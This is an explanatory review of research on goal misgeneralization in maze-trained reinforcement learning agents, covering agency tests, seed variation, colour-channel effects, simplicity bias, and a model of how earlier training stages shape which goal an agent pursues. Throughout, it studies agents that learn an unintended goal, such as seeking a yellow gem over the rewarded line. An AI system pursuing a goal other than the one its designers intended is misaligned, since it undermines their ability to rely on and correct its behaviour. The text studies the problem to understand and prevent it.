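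For the path that misgeneralizes, the difference of 15.9 means that the path is about 8 million times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. The wandering path is about 20 times as probable under the device explanation, although neither explanation fits it well. The test only compares the two explanations, so a result of "device" can simply mean that the system moved at random.

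The same calculation gives a probability for each goal R:

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) η(R)

Here η(R) is again the goal's prior probability. Suppose the gem and the line are equally likely beforehand, and the nine-step path above is perfect for the gem but includes one wrong move for the line. The odds are then 27 to 1 in favor of the gem, a probability of about 96%. Steps that are equally good for both goals do not change the odds. In one of Orseau and colleagues' mazes, the start of the object's path ruled out one balloon, but only later steps distinguished among the others.

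This method rarely scales because researchers have to solve the task separately for every candidate goal. That is easy in a grid with 400 squares and one possible goal per square. For a game like CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues mention the possibility of training a new agent on each candidate reward and using its behaviour as the prediction. One training run took them about 30 GPU hours, so even 400 goals would take about 12,000 GPU hours, and researchers would still have to calculate the probability of a path.

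The choice of devices matters as much. Orseau and colleagues note that if devices can be any computer program, one of them can contain an interpreter that runs any agent. Describing an agent as a device then adds only a fixed amount of complexity, and the evidence for agency can never exceed that amount. The gridworld test gives clear answers partly because its devices are simple. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result therefore depends on what the observer allows as a device. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible.

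Later measures use different comparisons. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) compares the probability of getting a policy by optimizing a randomly chosen reward with the probability of getting it by choosing a policy at random. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues measure how much better a goal predicts an agent's actions than uniform guessing does, allowing for any level of competence. A mouse that can go left or right scores 0.69 if it always goes towards the cheese and 0.19 if it does so 80% of the time. It also scores 0.69 if it always runs away from the cheese, because the goal predicts its behaviour just as well. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, too, have demonstrated their method only in small experiments.

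### How certain is 89%?

If the 102 episodes were independent and came from one agent, the standard error of the 89% is

√(0.89 × 0.11 / 102) ≈ 0.031

or about 3 percentage points. The usual 95% interval runs from 83% to 95%. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for percentages near 0 or 100, runs from 82% to 94%. An indifferent agent would take the gem about 51 times, with a standard error of about 5, so 91 times is far too many to be luck.

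This interval covers only the uncertainty in how often this one agent would take the gem over more mazes, not the variation between agents trained with different random seeds. Every new agent might take the gem 89% of the time, or most might always take the gem while a few always take the line. Researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities by testing one agent more thoroughly.

For that question, each training run counts as one observation. In one example from *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), all 50 seeds succeeded at a task, and the 95% Wilson interval for a new seed's chance of success runs from 92.9% to 100%. With one successful seed, the same formula gives 21% to 100%. So even if one agent clearly prefers the gem, most new agents could still prefer the line.

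When researchers average over k agents with m test episodes each, the standard error is approximately

√(σ² / k + p(1 − p) / (km))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true preference between agents and p is the average preference. Suppose σ is 20 percentage points and p is 50%. Five agents with 100 episodes each give a standard error of 9.2 points. Increasing the test to 1,000 episodes each only lowers it to 9.0. Spreading the same 5,000 episodes over 50 agents lowers it to 2.9.

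Sources disagree on how many seeds are enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls a result from one seed an anecdote. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) pooled results from many tasks and computed confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the training runs. The intervals were too narrow with 3 runs but good with 10. *Position* (2024) sets a minimum of 100 seeds for each combination of algorithm and environment. A conflict test usually uses a single environment, so it cannot gain precision by pooling tasks. The 100-seed minimum is therefore probably the better guide for estimating how often training produces a given preference.

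Langosco and colleagues report that the preference for the gem was consistent across several seeds, but they give only one percentage. Ramanauskas and Şimşek later trained 100 agents in their simplified maze, enough to see how much the preference varied between training runs. Brown and Young used one seed per agent, and argue that their many related training sequences serve a similar purpose to multiple seeds. Those sequences help identify patterns across the whole collection, but any single agent's scores could still depend a good deal on its seed.

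## How colour, shape and random seeds settle the choice

Langosco and colleagues' agent took the yellow gem over the red line in 89% of episodes, so colour seemed to influence its choice more than shape did. To find out where this preference came from, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the task and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. They traced much of the preference to the way a computer image stores colour. They also found that agents trained identically except for the random seed could end up with opposite preferences.

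### A hundred agents and three lines

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained each of 100 agents for 10 million steps to reach a yellow line in their 5-by-5 mazes, then tested every agent on the same 1,000 unseen mazes. A score of about 80% again counts as a full preference because the accidental pick-up rate is 20%. Competent agents average about 4 steps, while random agents average 96.

Testing the agents with a red line and a yellow gem reproduced the original result. Most of the agents stayed competent and strongly preferred the gem, although several had no preference. The researchers then gave the same agents a green line instead of the red one. Many went to the line just as competently, while others kept going to the gem. When the line was blue, some agents lost their competence.

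This is odd if the agents were weighing colour against shape. The red and green lines both have the right shape and the wrong colour, so an agent that wanted yellow things should have kept taking the gem. Someone who tested only the green line might have concluded that many of these agents preferred shape, whereas testing only the red line would have led to the opposite conclusion.

### Yellow is two signals

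The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, called *colour channels*, one each for red, green and blue. A yellow pixel has high values in the red and green channels and zero in the blue one. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by looking for a bright line in the red channel, the green channel or both, and it earns the same reward whichever it uses.

The effect is easiest to follow on a plain black background, where an object with no green is invisible in the green channel.

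| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | line | line | nothing |
| Red line | line | nothing | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line | nothing |
| Blue line | nothing | nothing | line |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem | nothing |

In the test with the red line, only the gem appears in the green channel, so an agent that relies on that channel goes to the gem and appears to prefer colour. In the test with the green line, both objects appear in the green channel. The line looks exactly as the yellow line did in training, and the gem is equally bright but the wrong shape, so the same agent goes to the line and appears to prefer shape. An agent that relies on the red channel does the reverse, choosing the red line over the gem and the gem over the green line.

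Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the misgeneralization happens mainly through colour. Shape still plays a part in this account. An agent that responded only to brightness in the green channel would have no reason to choose the green line over the gem, so the agents that did choose it must have learned something about lines as well. The agents' goal is probably closer to "a bright line in the green channel" than to "yellow things" or "lines".

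Some agents also can't have relied on a single colour channel, because an agent that did would have taken the gem in exactly one of the two tests. Nearly all the agents took the gem when the line was red, and many took it when the line was green, so some must have taken it both times. Those agents may have used both channels, since the gem is bright in both and each line in only one. The uneven background textures also make the results harder to interpret, so the researchers trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds.

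Testing a red line against a green line removes shape from the comparison. The new agents split roughly evenly between the two, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. The researchers then checked whether an agent's preference between the lines predicted its preference in the original test. An agent that goes to the green line presumably relies on the green channel, where a red line is invisible, so it should also choose the yellow gem over a red line. A regression across the 100 agents gave an R² of 0.56, so the first preference accounts for 56% of the variation in the second.

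That is decent support for the channel explanation, but it leaves 44% of the variation unexplained. Chance in the tests can account for very little of this, because each agent's score, measured over 1,000 episodes, has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. Some agents also contradict the explanation. Agent-8894 (the number is its seed) preferred the green line to the red line, but also the red line to the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it had learned to look for lines and preferred green ones.

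The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. A red line appears in only one channel, so the agents had no choice of channel, and the researchers expected no misgeneralization. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly. In the red channel the yellow line looks just like the line they had trained on, so it is unclear why about half of them chose the gem. The researchers offer no explanation, but the agents may have been avoiding the green in the yellow line. Some of them also steered around green lines, which look the same as yellow lines in the green channel.

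### What a seed can change

The seed fixed the network's starting weights and the mazes the agent trained on. To see how far the seed could change the outcome, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is bright in all three colour channels, which gives an agent more ways to find it. They then tested each agent on 11 choices between two objects, with 1,000 mazes per choice.

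Most agents behaved in broadly similar ways, but some behaved in rare ways. Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 to strongly prefer a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Agent-2875 did worse than a random agent when choosing between two lines of pure red, green or blue, yet it strongly favoured purple lines. Agent-56 and Agent-3824 did not prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel. Agent-2505 had no colour preference and was competent in every test.

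The researchers found these agents by searching 11,264 measurements for anything unusual, and a search like that will always find something. The individual preferences are still real, because each is based on 1,000 episodes, but how common such agents are remains uncertain. One agent in 512 gives a 95% Wilson interval of roughly 1 in 2,900 to 1 in 90. If the true rate is 1 in 512, a study of 100 seeds has an 82% chance of missing such an agent. A hundred seeds can therefore be enough to measure the usual preference but provide little information about rare ones.

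One seed controlled both the starting weights and the mazes, so the experiment can't show which made the difference. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) uses a design that could separate the effects of starting weights and training data. Its models learn to classify strings of brackets, and the training examples fit either of two rules: the brackets nest properly, or there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A separate "shuffle seed" controls only the order of the training examples, so researchers can change the order while keeping the starting weights the same.

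It is also unclear how much of this carries over to larger systems. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared language models of five sizes, with ten training runs at each size, and found that training was largely stable from seed to seed, with some exceptions. That stability is reassuring about general performance, but it doesn't rule out differences like those among the maze agents. Nearly all of those agents learned to reach the yellow line, and their differences appeared only when researchers separated cues that had always gone together.

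### Which cues image classifiers pick

Earlier experiments with image classifiers had found much less variation between seeds. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used pictures of ten shapes in ten colours and ten textures. They trained networks on labels that either of two features predicted perfectly. Then they froze each network and trained a linear classifier (a *decoder*) to read each feature from the network's internal activity. Colour was much easier to decode than shape when both predicted the label, and shape was likewise easier than texture. Sometimes the less decodable feature was harder to decode than it had been before training.

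The same ranking appeared in untrained networks, where colour was the easiest feature to decode from the random weights, followed by shape and then texture. Hermann and Lampinen therefore suggest examining an untrained network to predict, with little compute, which features it will learn to use.

In a second experiment, they gave the harder feature an advantage. The inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros. A network could extract the easy feature from the first half with a weighted sum, but the hard feature, in the second half, required a nonlinear combination of bits. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did. When the easy feature matched the label only 80% of the time, the networks already relied on it more, although they would have scored higher using the hard one. The networks trained on only 256 examples, and more data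 might have changed the result. Still, if ease can outweigh a ten-percentage-point difference in accuracy, it can also decide between features that match the label equally often.

Scimeca and colleagues ran the tied version with three kinds of network and ten sets of starting weights. Their pictures of simple objects varied in colour, size, shape and orientation, all of which predicted the label equally well. Every kind of network relied on colour. For two of the three kinds, accuracy on each of the other cues fell to 33%, which is chance with three labels. When the researchers left colour out, the networks relied on size instead. On photographs of faces, they relied on ethnicity more than gender, and on gender more than age. The starting weights made little difference to these rankings.

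The seed may matter most when little else favours one feature over another, which would explain why the classifiers and the maze agents differed. The classifiers found colour much easier to learn than shape, so nearly every run learned colour. On a black background, a yellow line looks the same in the red and green channels, so neither is easier to use and chance can decide between them. The balance still isn't perfect. Agents that preferred the red line to the green one lost some competence and the others did not, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the colours of the maze walls or the mouse may be the reason. Brown and Young saved some computation by assuming that red and blue goals would behave alike, since each occupies one channel. That is reasonable only if the rest of the picture is alike in both channels.

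Different types of network can make different choices between the same tied cues, although Scimeca and colleagues thought that the ranking depended on the cues alone. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two small networks pretrained on handwritten digits whose texture always matched the label. When texture and digit later conflicted, a convolutional network, which builds up its output from small patches of the image, followed the texture 90% of the time. An attention-based network, which combines information from across the image, followed the texture 40% of the time and named the digit correctly 48% of the time.

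The result of a conflict test depends on the pictures used, just as the result of a maze test depends on the objects in the maze. A well-known set of test images combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, and networks trained on photographs tend to follow the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of these images show one of the two cues badly. When convolutional networks could answer with any of their labels, they named the object that supplied the shape only 4% of the time and the one that supplied the texture 21% of the time. Such a test is therefore little help in predicting how a network would choose between two cues it could recognize equally well.

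Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) avoided conflicts between cues in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* by degrading one feature at a time. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they destroyed local shape by cutting the picture into small patches and shuffling them. So a network can follow texture when the cues conflict and still depend mostly on shape in ordinary pictures. The preference measured in a conflict may partly reflect which cue is easier to see.

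A network may also learn a cue that it doesn't act on. In a 2020 experiment, Harshay Shah and colleagues paired each handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and found that networks based their answers entirely on the digit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the task, examines the top-ranked components of the trained networks, and finds that the networks generally do pick up information from the photographs. A network can also use a feature that accounts for little of its internal activity. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a network that learned to report both an easy feature and a hard one perfectly. The easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variation in its internal activity and the hard one for about 5%. How strongly a feature shows up inside a network is a poor guide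 to whether the network uses it, which is a reason to put more weight on Hermann and Lampinen's behavioural tests than on their decoders.

### Does the simplest goal win?

Many of these results fit the idea that learners pick the simplest goal that earns the reward. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, an online post about a discussion between two researchers, applies this idea to agents. A simple goal takes fewer of the network's parameters to specify, leaving the rest free to vary. More parameter settings therefore produce that goal, so training should be more likely to reach one of them. The post gives the example of CoinRun, where the agent should learn "go to the end of the level" rather than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level", and it did. The post describes this whole explanation as a guess.

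Which goal seems simpler depends on how researchers describe the goals. "Pick up the coin" would have earned the same reward without mentioning the end of the level, and it isn't obviously more complicated than "go to the end". If researchers choose the description after seeing what the agent did, they can nearly always make the goal it pursued look simple.

To avoid this, one has to measure simplicity separately. Scimeca and colleagues measured it by finding the smallest network that could learn each cue with less than 1% training error. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even the largest network they tried, with 273,000 parameters, could not learn orientation to that accuracy. The networks preferred the cues in the same order, with colour first. A random ranking of four cues would match one time in 24, so the agreement is encouraging but not conclusive.

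They explain it with a result about choosing a network's parameters at random. The probability of getting a particular function f has an upper limit:

p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is the function's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that computes it, and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. If a is 1, a function whose shortest program is ten bits longer has a limit about 1,000 times lower. The formula implies that complex functions are rare, but an upper limit doesn't guarantee that any given simple function is common. It also describes randomly chosen parameters, whereas training changes parameters in a particular direction. A commenter on the post makes a related objection, that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than how many solutions there are. Lampinen and colleagues report some evidence for this. When they trained a network on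 the hard feature first, the gap between how strongly it represented the two features narrowed but did not close.

Researchers also disagree about what simplicity is. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists definitions based on the number of straight pieces in a decision boundary, how slowly a function varies, the size of model needed to learn it, and how easily it can be decoded before training. He expects these to agree in most practical cases, except in carefully constructed tasks, which include ambiguous training experiments. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) raises the possibility that networks favour patterns that are frequent in their training data, and that simple patterns just happen to be frequent.

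For the yellow-line agents, the simplest goal in English is probably "go to the yellow thing". In terms of the three channels, that goal requires high red, high green and low blue. Looking for brightness in just the red channel or just the green channel takes only one of those conditions, and any measure of simplicity that treats the channels alike must give these two goals the same score. Simplicity might explain why an agent uses one channel instead of checking all three, but not why it uses red rather than green, or green rather than red. That choice determines whether the agent seems to prefer colour or shape in a given test.

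The more familiar prediction, that colour will influence agents more than shape because colour is simpler, holds for the red line but fails for many of the agents tested with the green one. It also fails in Brown and Young's mazes, where shape usually had more influence than colour.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, have the best evidence that simplicity can predict a choice in advance. They treat learning as compression. The total cost of using a cue is the number of bits needed to describe a model that uses it, plus the extra bits needed to correct the model's errors on N training examples:

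cost = L + N × D

Here L is the length of the model's description and D is the average correction per example. A simple cue has a low L, but if it is less reliable it has a higher D. The learner should switch to the more complex and more reliable cue when N reaches

N* = (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex)

If the complex cue costs 1,000 more bits and saves 0.1 bits per example, the switch should come at 10,000 examples.

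To test this, they used handwritten digits that also carried a colour and a faint pattern at the edge. They estimated L by training networks on data in which only one cue was informative and adding up the errors the networks made while learning it, so a cue that a network can learn from a few examples counts as simple. They then trained new networks on all the cues together and recorded where the switch occurred. Across different levels of noise and complexity, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The real networks moved from one cue to the other gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch.

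This measure of simplicity is specific to the learner, since a different network might find a different cue easy. The formula still makes a real prediction, because how fast a network learns each cue alone need not determine which it uses when both are available. If both cues predict the reward perfectly in ambiguous training, D is zero for each, and the learner should always use the cue with the lower L, however much data it sees. If L is also equal for both cues, as it nearly is for the red and green channels, the formula does not predict which one the learner will use.

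Predicting what a single maze agent will do would require measuring that agent's own network before training. Decoders like Hermann and Lampinen's could be used to test whether a line's position is easier to read from the untrained network when the line is red or when it is green. If the result predicted which line each of the 100 agents later preferred, part of the apparent luck would come from the starting weights. If it did not, the mazes each agent happened to train on would be the more likely cause.

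## How earlier training settles the choice

The yellow-line agents all began with random weights. Many systems instead begin a task with weights from earlier training, as language models do when they are trained to be helpful after learning from a large body of documents. Those weights may already favour one of two tied cues. In May 2026, Brown and Young measured how much this matters by varying what their maze agents had learned to seek before the last stage of training.

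### One or two stages

In each stage of training, an agent was rewarded for reaching one particular object out of 12. The objects were crosses, pluses, diamonds and rings, each in red, blue or black. Some agents trained on a single object. Others had a second stage, in which the same network was rewarded for reaching a different object that could share a colour or a shape with the first. The first analysis covers 108 agents, and the full data set covers 298.

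The mazes were 8-by-8 grids in which each square had a 20% chance of being a wall. Brown and Young threw out any maze with an open square that the agent couldn't reach, so every level was solvable. The agent saw each square as a block of 16 by 16 pixels.

For the tests, Brown and Young added a colour (green) and two shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond) that no agent had seen in training. This made four colours and six shapes, which combine into 24 objects, and every agent was tested on all 276 pairs of them. Each agent therefore has 24 Elo scores, which correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of held-out pairs. An agent's score for a single feature is the average of its scores for the objects with that feature, so its score for red averages its scores for the six red objects.

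Most scores were below zero (the score for "no goal") because agents typically left most objects alone. Agents trained on more colours and shapes pursued more of the objects.

### What persists and what gets held back

Even in agents trained in a single stage, some features influenced choices more than others. Brown and Young call this *salience*. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds. On average, shape had more influence than colour. The cross was the most salient feature. Black was the least salient, probably because the maze walls are also black, and agents trained on black objects chose by shape instead.

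Training on one feature also changed the value of others that were not part of the goal. Brown and Young call this *feature confusion*. In the model they later fitted to the data, training on a diamond raises the value of a circle, and training on a cross lowers the value of a ring.

Agents kept preferences from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither feature had been rewarded since the first stage. To check that this was general, Brown and Young compared agents whose first object had a given feature with agents trained identically except that another feature replaced it. The feature's score was much higher in the first group, whether or not the two stages had anything else in common. This *persistence* has a parallel inside networks. *Learned feature representations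 are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) found that features learned earlier tended to account for more of a network's internal activity.

When the two objects shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more and the new one less. Agents that trained on a red object and then on a red cross valued red more than if red had appeared only in the second stage. They valued the cross shape much less than agents that had trained on the red cross alone, even though the cross is the most salient feature. Brown and Young call the first effect *strengthening* and the second *inhibition*.

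This is probably because an agent that already seeks red things will reach a red cross without learning anything about crosses. It then has little reward left to gain, so training does little to make it value the new shape. The training curves fit this explanation. Reward usually dropped when the second stage began and then recovered quickly, but in some runs it did not drop, because the new object had a feature the agent already pursued.

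*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* describes a similar effect from animal psychology. An animal that has learned to associate a light flash with food sometimes fails to learn that a second signal predicts the food equally well.

Inhibition makes the order of the stages matter. The agent learns the first shape in full, but the second shape has to compete with a colour the agent already values. Brown and Young compared pairs of agents that had trained on the same two objects in opposite orders. When the objects shared a feature, the unshared features often had quite different scores depending on which stage they came from. When the objects had no features in common, order had no strong effect.

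### Training as a projection

Brown and Young's model of these effects, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with a list w of ten numbers, as many as there are features in the tests. An object is a list φ of ones and zeros that marks which colour and shape it has. Its value to the agent is

v = φ · Sw

S is the *saliency matrix*, a ten-by-ten table that is the same for every agent. It sets how fast each feature gains value and how much learning about one feature affects the value of another. If the object is alone in the maze, the model predicts that the agent will reach it with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−v), the logistic function used for the Elo scores.

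The model then imitates training by adjusting w in small steps to increase

J = p + τh(p)

Here h(p) is the entropy of the outcome, which is highest at p = 50% and falls to zero as the outcome becomes certain. Without the entropy term, the object's value would keep growing as long as training continued. The constant τ sets how strongly the term limits this growth.

The direction of each step comes from the chain rule. The derivative of J with respect to p is 1 + τ log((1 − p)/p), which equals 1 − τv because (1 − p)/p is e^−v. The derivative of p with respect to v is p(1 − p), and the derivative of v with respect to w is Sᵀφ. Multiplying the three gives

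∇J = (1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ

Learning stops when v = 1/τ, since p(1 − p) is never zero. Until then, every step is along the same line, Sᵀφ. The final weights must therefore be the starting weights w₀ plus some multiple of Sᵀφ, and the condition v = 1/τ fixes the multiple:

w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

This is a *projection*. The weights that give the object a value of exactly 1/τ form a flat surface, and Sᵀφ is perpendicular to it, so training carries the weights to the nearest point on the surface. In other words, it makes the smallest change to w that brings the object up to its target value. A second stage starts from that point and projects onto the surface for the second object. (In practice the model takes 100 small steps, so the formula is a close approximation.)

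In the simplest case, S is the identity matrix, so all features are equally salient and there is no spillover. Suppose the starting weights are zero and the target value is 2. Training on a red cross adds 2 in total, split equally between the two features, so red and cross each get a weight of 1. If the agent then trains on a red ring, the object is already worth 1 because it is red, so training adds only 1 more, again split equally. Red rises to 1.5, ring rises to 0.5, and cross stays at 1.

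| Training | Red | Cross | Ring | Value of red cross | Value of red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Red ring only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |

The third row shows all the effects. The cross keeps its value (persistence), red gets more value than either object alone would have given it (strengthening), and the ring gets half the value it would have had without the first stage (inhibition). The fourth row shows the effect of order.

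If this agent has to choose between the two objects, the model predicts that it will go to the red cross 59% of the time, the red ring 36% and neither 5%. When it reaches either object, it chooses the cross 62% of the time. It thus prefers the object that stopped earning it a reward to the one it has just been trained to reach. The second stage doesn't correct this preference because it includes no red crosses.

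The first stage also affects which cue the agent seems to prefer. An agent trained only on the red ring values red and ring equally, so it would be indifferent between a red diamond and a blue ring. An agent trained on the red cross and then the red ring values the red diamond at 1.5 and the blue ring at 0.5, and it would take the red diamond in 73% of the episodes in which it reached either. A researcher who knew only about the last stage might conclude that the network naturally favours colour.

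If the objects share no features, the two projections do not interfere. Training on a red cross and a blue ring, in either order, gives red, cross, blue and ring a value of 1 each, which agrees with what Brown and Young observed.

Adding the red cross to the second stage as an unrewarded distractor changes the outcome by turning that stage into a series of distinguishing episodes, in which an agent loses reward if it goes to the cross. When training begins on the red ring, the agent from the example would go to the ring 24% of the time, to the cross 67% and to neither 9%. In the model, each step changes the ring, cross and red weights in the proportions +0.76, −0.67 and +0.09. The agent learns mainly to seek rings and avoid crosses, and its weight on red hardly changes because both objects are red.

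The saliency matrix that Brown and Young fitted to their data divides the value unequally between shape and color. Training on a red cross from zero weights would give about 67% of the object's value to the cross shape and 33% to red. For a red diamond, 44% would go to the shape and 56% to red. These splits match the preferences of the two single-stage agents. The fitted τ of 0.698 makes the target value about 1.4, enough for an agent to reach a lone goal object 81% of the time.

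### Predicting choices from a training history

Latent policy gradients are meant to predict, from the training history alone, the test behavior that the Elo scores describe. Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers, shared by all 298 agents: the 55 entries of the saliency matrix that they allowed to be nonzero, τ, and a common starting weight. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and observed shares of the three outcomes (one object, the other, or neither). The divergence is zero for a perfect prediction. They also fitted four altered versions of the model.

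| Version | Error on all agents | Error on held-out agents | Fitted to one stage, tested on two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Values pairs of features, no spillover | 0.161 | 0.164 | 0.201 |
| No spillover | 0.177 | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 |

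The first stage clearly matters, because the version that uses only the last stage does much worse than the full model. In pairs that are not near-ties, it picks the favourite 77.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the full model. The evidence that order matters is weaker. The version that ignores order picks the favourite in 87.1% of the same pairs. On held-out agents, the full model beats it by 0.002, and each model's figure has a standard error of about 0.003.

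The worked example suggests why ignoring order makes so little difference. A version that brought the red cross and the red ring up to a value of 2 together would end with red at 1.33 and each shape at 0.67. It would still have a stronger red and weaker shapes, and would miss only that the cross should be worth more than the ring. Order also doesn't matter for agents that trained in one stage or whose two objects had nothing in common, and both groups count towards the average.

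The last column is a better test of the effect of order. Single-stage agents have no order of stages, so both versions should learn practically the same saliency matrix from them. The versions differ only in how they combine the stages when predicting for the other agents, where the full model's error is 8% lower. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for a fairly small part of the variation in preferences, and that their model may not yet capture these effects properly.

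The model assumes that the values of an object's features add up, so being red is worth the same to an agent whether the object is a cross or a ring. Brown and Young estimated how much error this assumption adds by fitting values directly to each agent's choices. The error fell to 0.092 when every object had its own value, but could not go below 0.125 when each feature had a value and these were added together. Adding values for pairs of features also improved the version of the model without spillover. Some agents evidently do value combinations of features, but addition is a good first approximation. The full model achieves about 79% of the reduction in error between guessing and the best fit with separate object values, and no additive model could achieve more than 88%.

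The single random seed per agent is a more serious limitation. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* that the strength of image classifiers' preference for shape over colour varied greatly between seeds, and rose and fell during a single training run, while accuracy stayed nearly the same. Some of the model's unexplained error could therefore be variation between seeds, which no model based on training history could predict. Brown and Young could have estimated how much of the error came from this variation by using two or three seeds for each history.

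They also used only one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages. They did not test much longer training, which they say might weaken the influence of both salience and earlier goals.

### Why shape won here and colour won in the yellow-line maze

In the yellow-line maze, Langosco and colleagues' agent went for the object with the right colour. In Brown and Young's experiments, shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did. Brown and Young attribute this to the inductive biases of convolutional networks. They cite Ritter and colleagues, whose classifiers grouped an object with one of the same shape rather than one of the same colour in 68% of cases on one set of pictures and 97% on another.

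That is weak support, because those classifiers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An object's shape usually predicts its label better than its colour does, so the networks may have learned their preference from the labels. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested networks on negatives, which keep a picture's shapes but change its colours. Networks that were about equally accurate on ordinary pictures differed widely on the negatives, depending on their design, training data and starting weights. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no intrinsic preference for shape. When Hermann and Lampinen trained such networks from scratch on tied cues, the networks relied on colour, as Scimeca and colleagues also found.

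A difference between the networks does not obviously explain the reversal either. Brown and Young used a plain network with three convolutional layers, while Langosco and colleagues used a deeper one with residual connections, which let information skip past layers. In some of the 2024 experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, plain convolutional networks represented colour more strongly and residual ones represented shape more strongly, the opposite of what would explain the maze results. This pattern is fragile, because adding more objects to the pictures and reducing the number of labels made the residual networks represent colour more strongly too. The experiments also measured what a network represents, not which object an agent would choose.

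No one has run the two maze experiments with only one difference between them, so the remaining explanations are conjectures. They concern how large the objects appear to the agent, which shapes the researchers chose, and how the colours are coded.

Shape plausibly had more influence in Brown and Young's experiment because the resolution was high enough for the agents to see it. Each of their objects filled 16 by 16 pixels. In the largest of the original yellow-line mazes, the gem and the line covered between one and four pixels when they were visible at all, which is enough to show colour but hardly any shape. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) gives this explanation some indirect support. In pictures that contained a circle and a square, whose colours predicted the label equally well, a network relied more on the larger shape.

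But resolution can't be the whole explanation, because most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line in 5-by-5 mazes, where each square is nearly 13 pixels wide.

Whether shape has more influence than colour depends on the shape. In Brown and Young's fitted model, the strength of a feature is 8.9 for the cross, about 6.1 for the plus and the ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for the diamond. Black, at 1.6, lowers the average for colour. If they had trained only on red and blue diamonds, they would probably have reported that colour has more influence than shape. The diagonal line may also be a weak shape, which would explain the result in the yellow-line maze. This is a guess, and the strength of the cross is some evidence against it, since a cross is made of two diagonal lines.

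The yellow gem shares two colour channels with the line from training, while the red line shares only one, so the original test may have favoured colour.

Brown and Young's red, blue and green each use a single channel, and their mazes have black walls and open squares that are not black. If the open squares are white, a red cross is dark in the green and blue channels, and a blue cross is dark in the red and green ones. The two look the same in the green channel, so an agent that relied on that channel would go to crosses of either colour. It would seem to prefer shape, for much the same reason that some of the yellow-line agents seemed to prefer colour. On a black background, by contrast, a blue cross would be invisible in the red channel, and an agent that had learned to find red crosses in that channel would have no reason to approach it.

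The last of these conjectures is the easiest to test. Researchers could train Brown and Young's agents again on single objects, once with white open squares and once with open squares in a dark colour other than black, keeping the shapes and resolution the same. If the agents' preference for shape came from the shared green channel, it should weaken on the dark squares. If it didn't weaken, researchers could vary the shapes next, for instance by putting the yellow line and the gem into the same mazes.

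## Hiding a cue during training

*Masking* means hiding or removing a cue from some or all training observations. In the yellow-line maze, a designer could mask colour by making every line grey in some or all episodes. A designer who does not know which cue to hide can remove a different random set of features each time. The system can also learn what to mask, using a small extra network that dims parts of the picture. Most research on masking aims to make robots and game-playing agents perform better in unfamiliar conditions, so it rarely measures which of two goals an agent prefers.

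### What hiding the colour rules out

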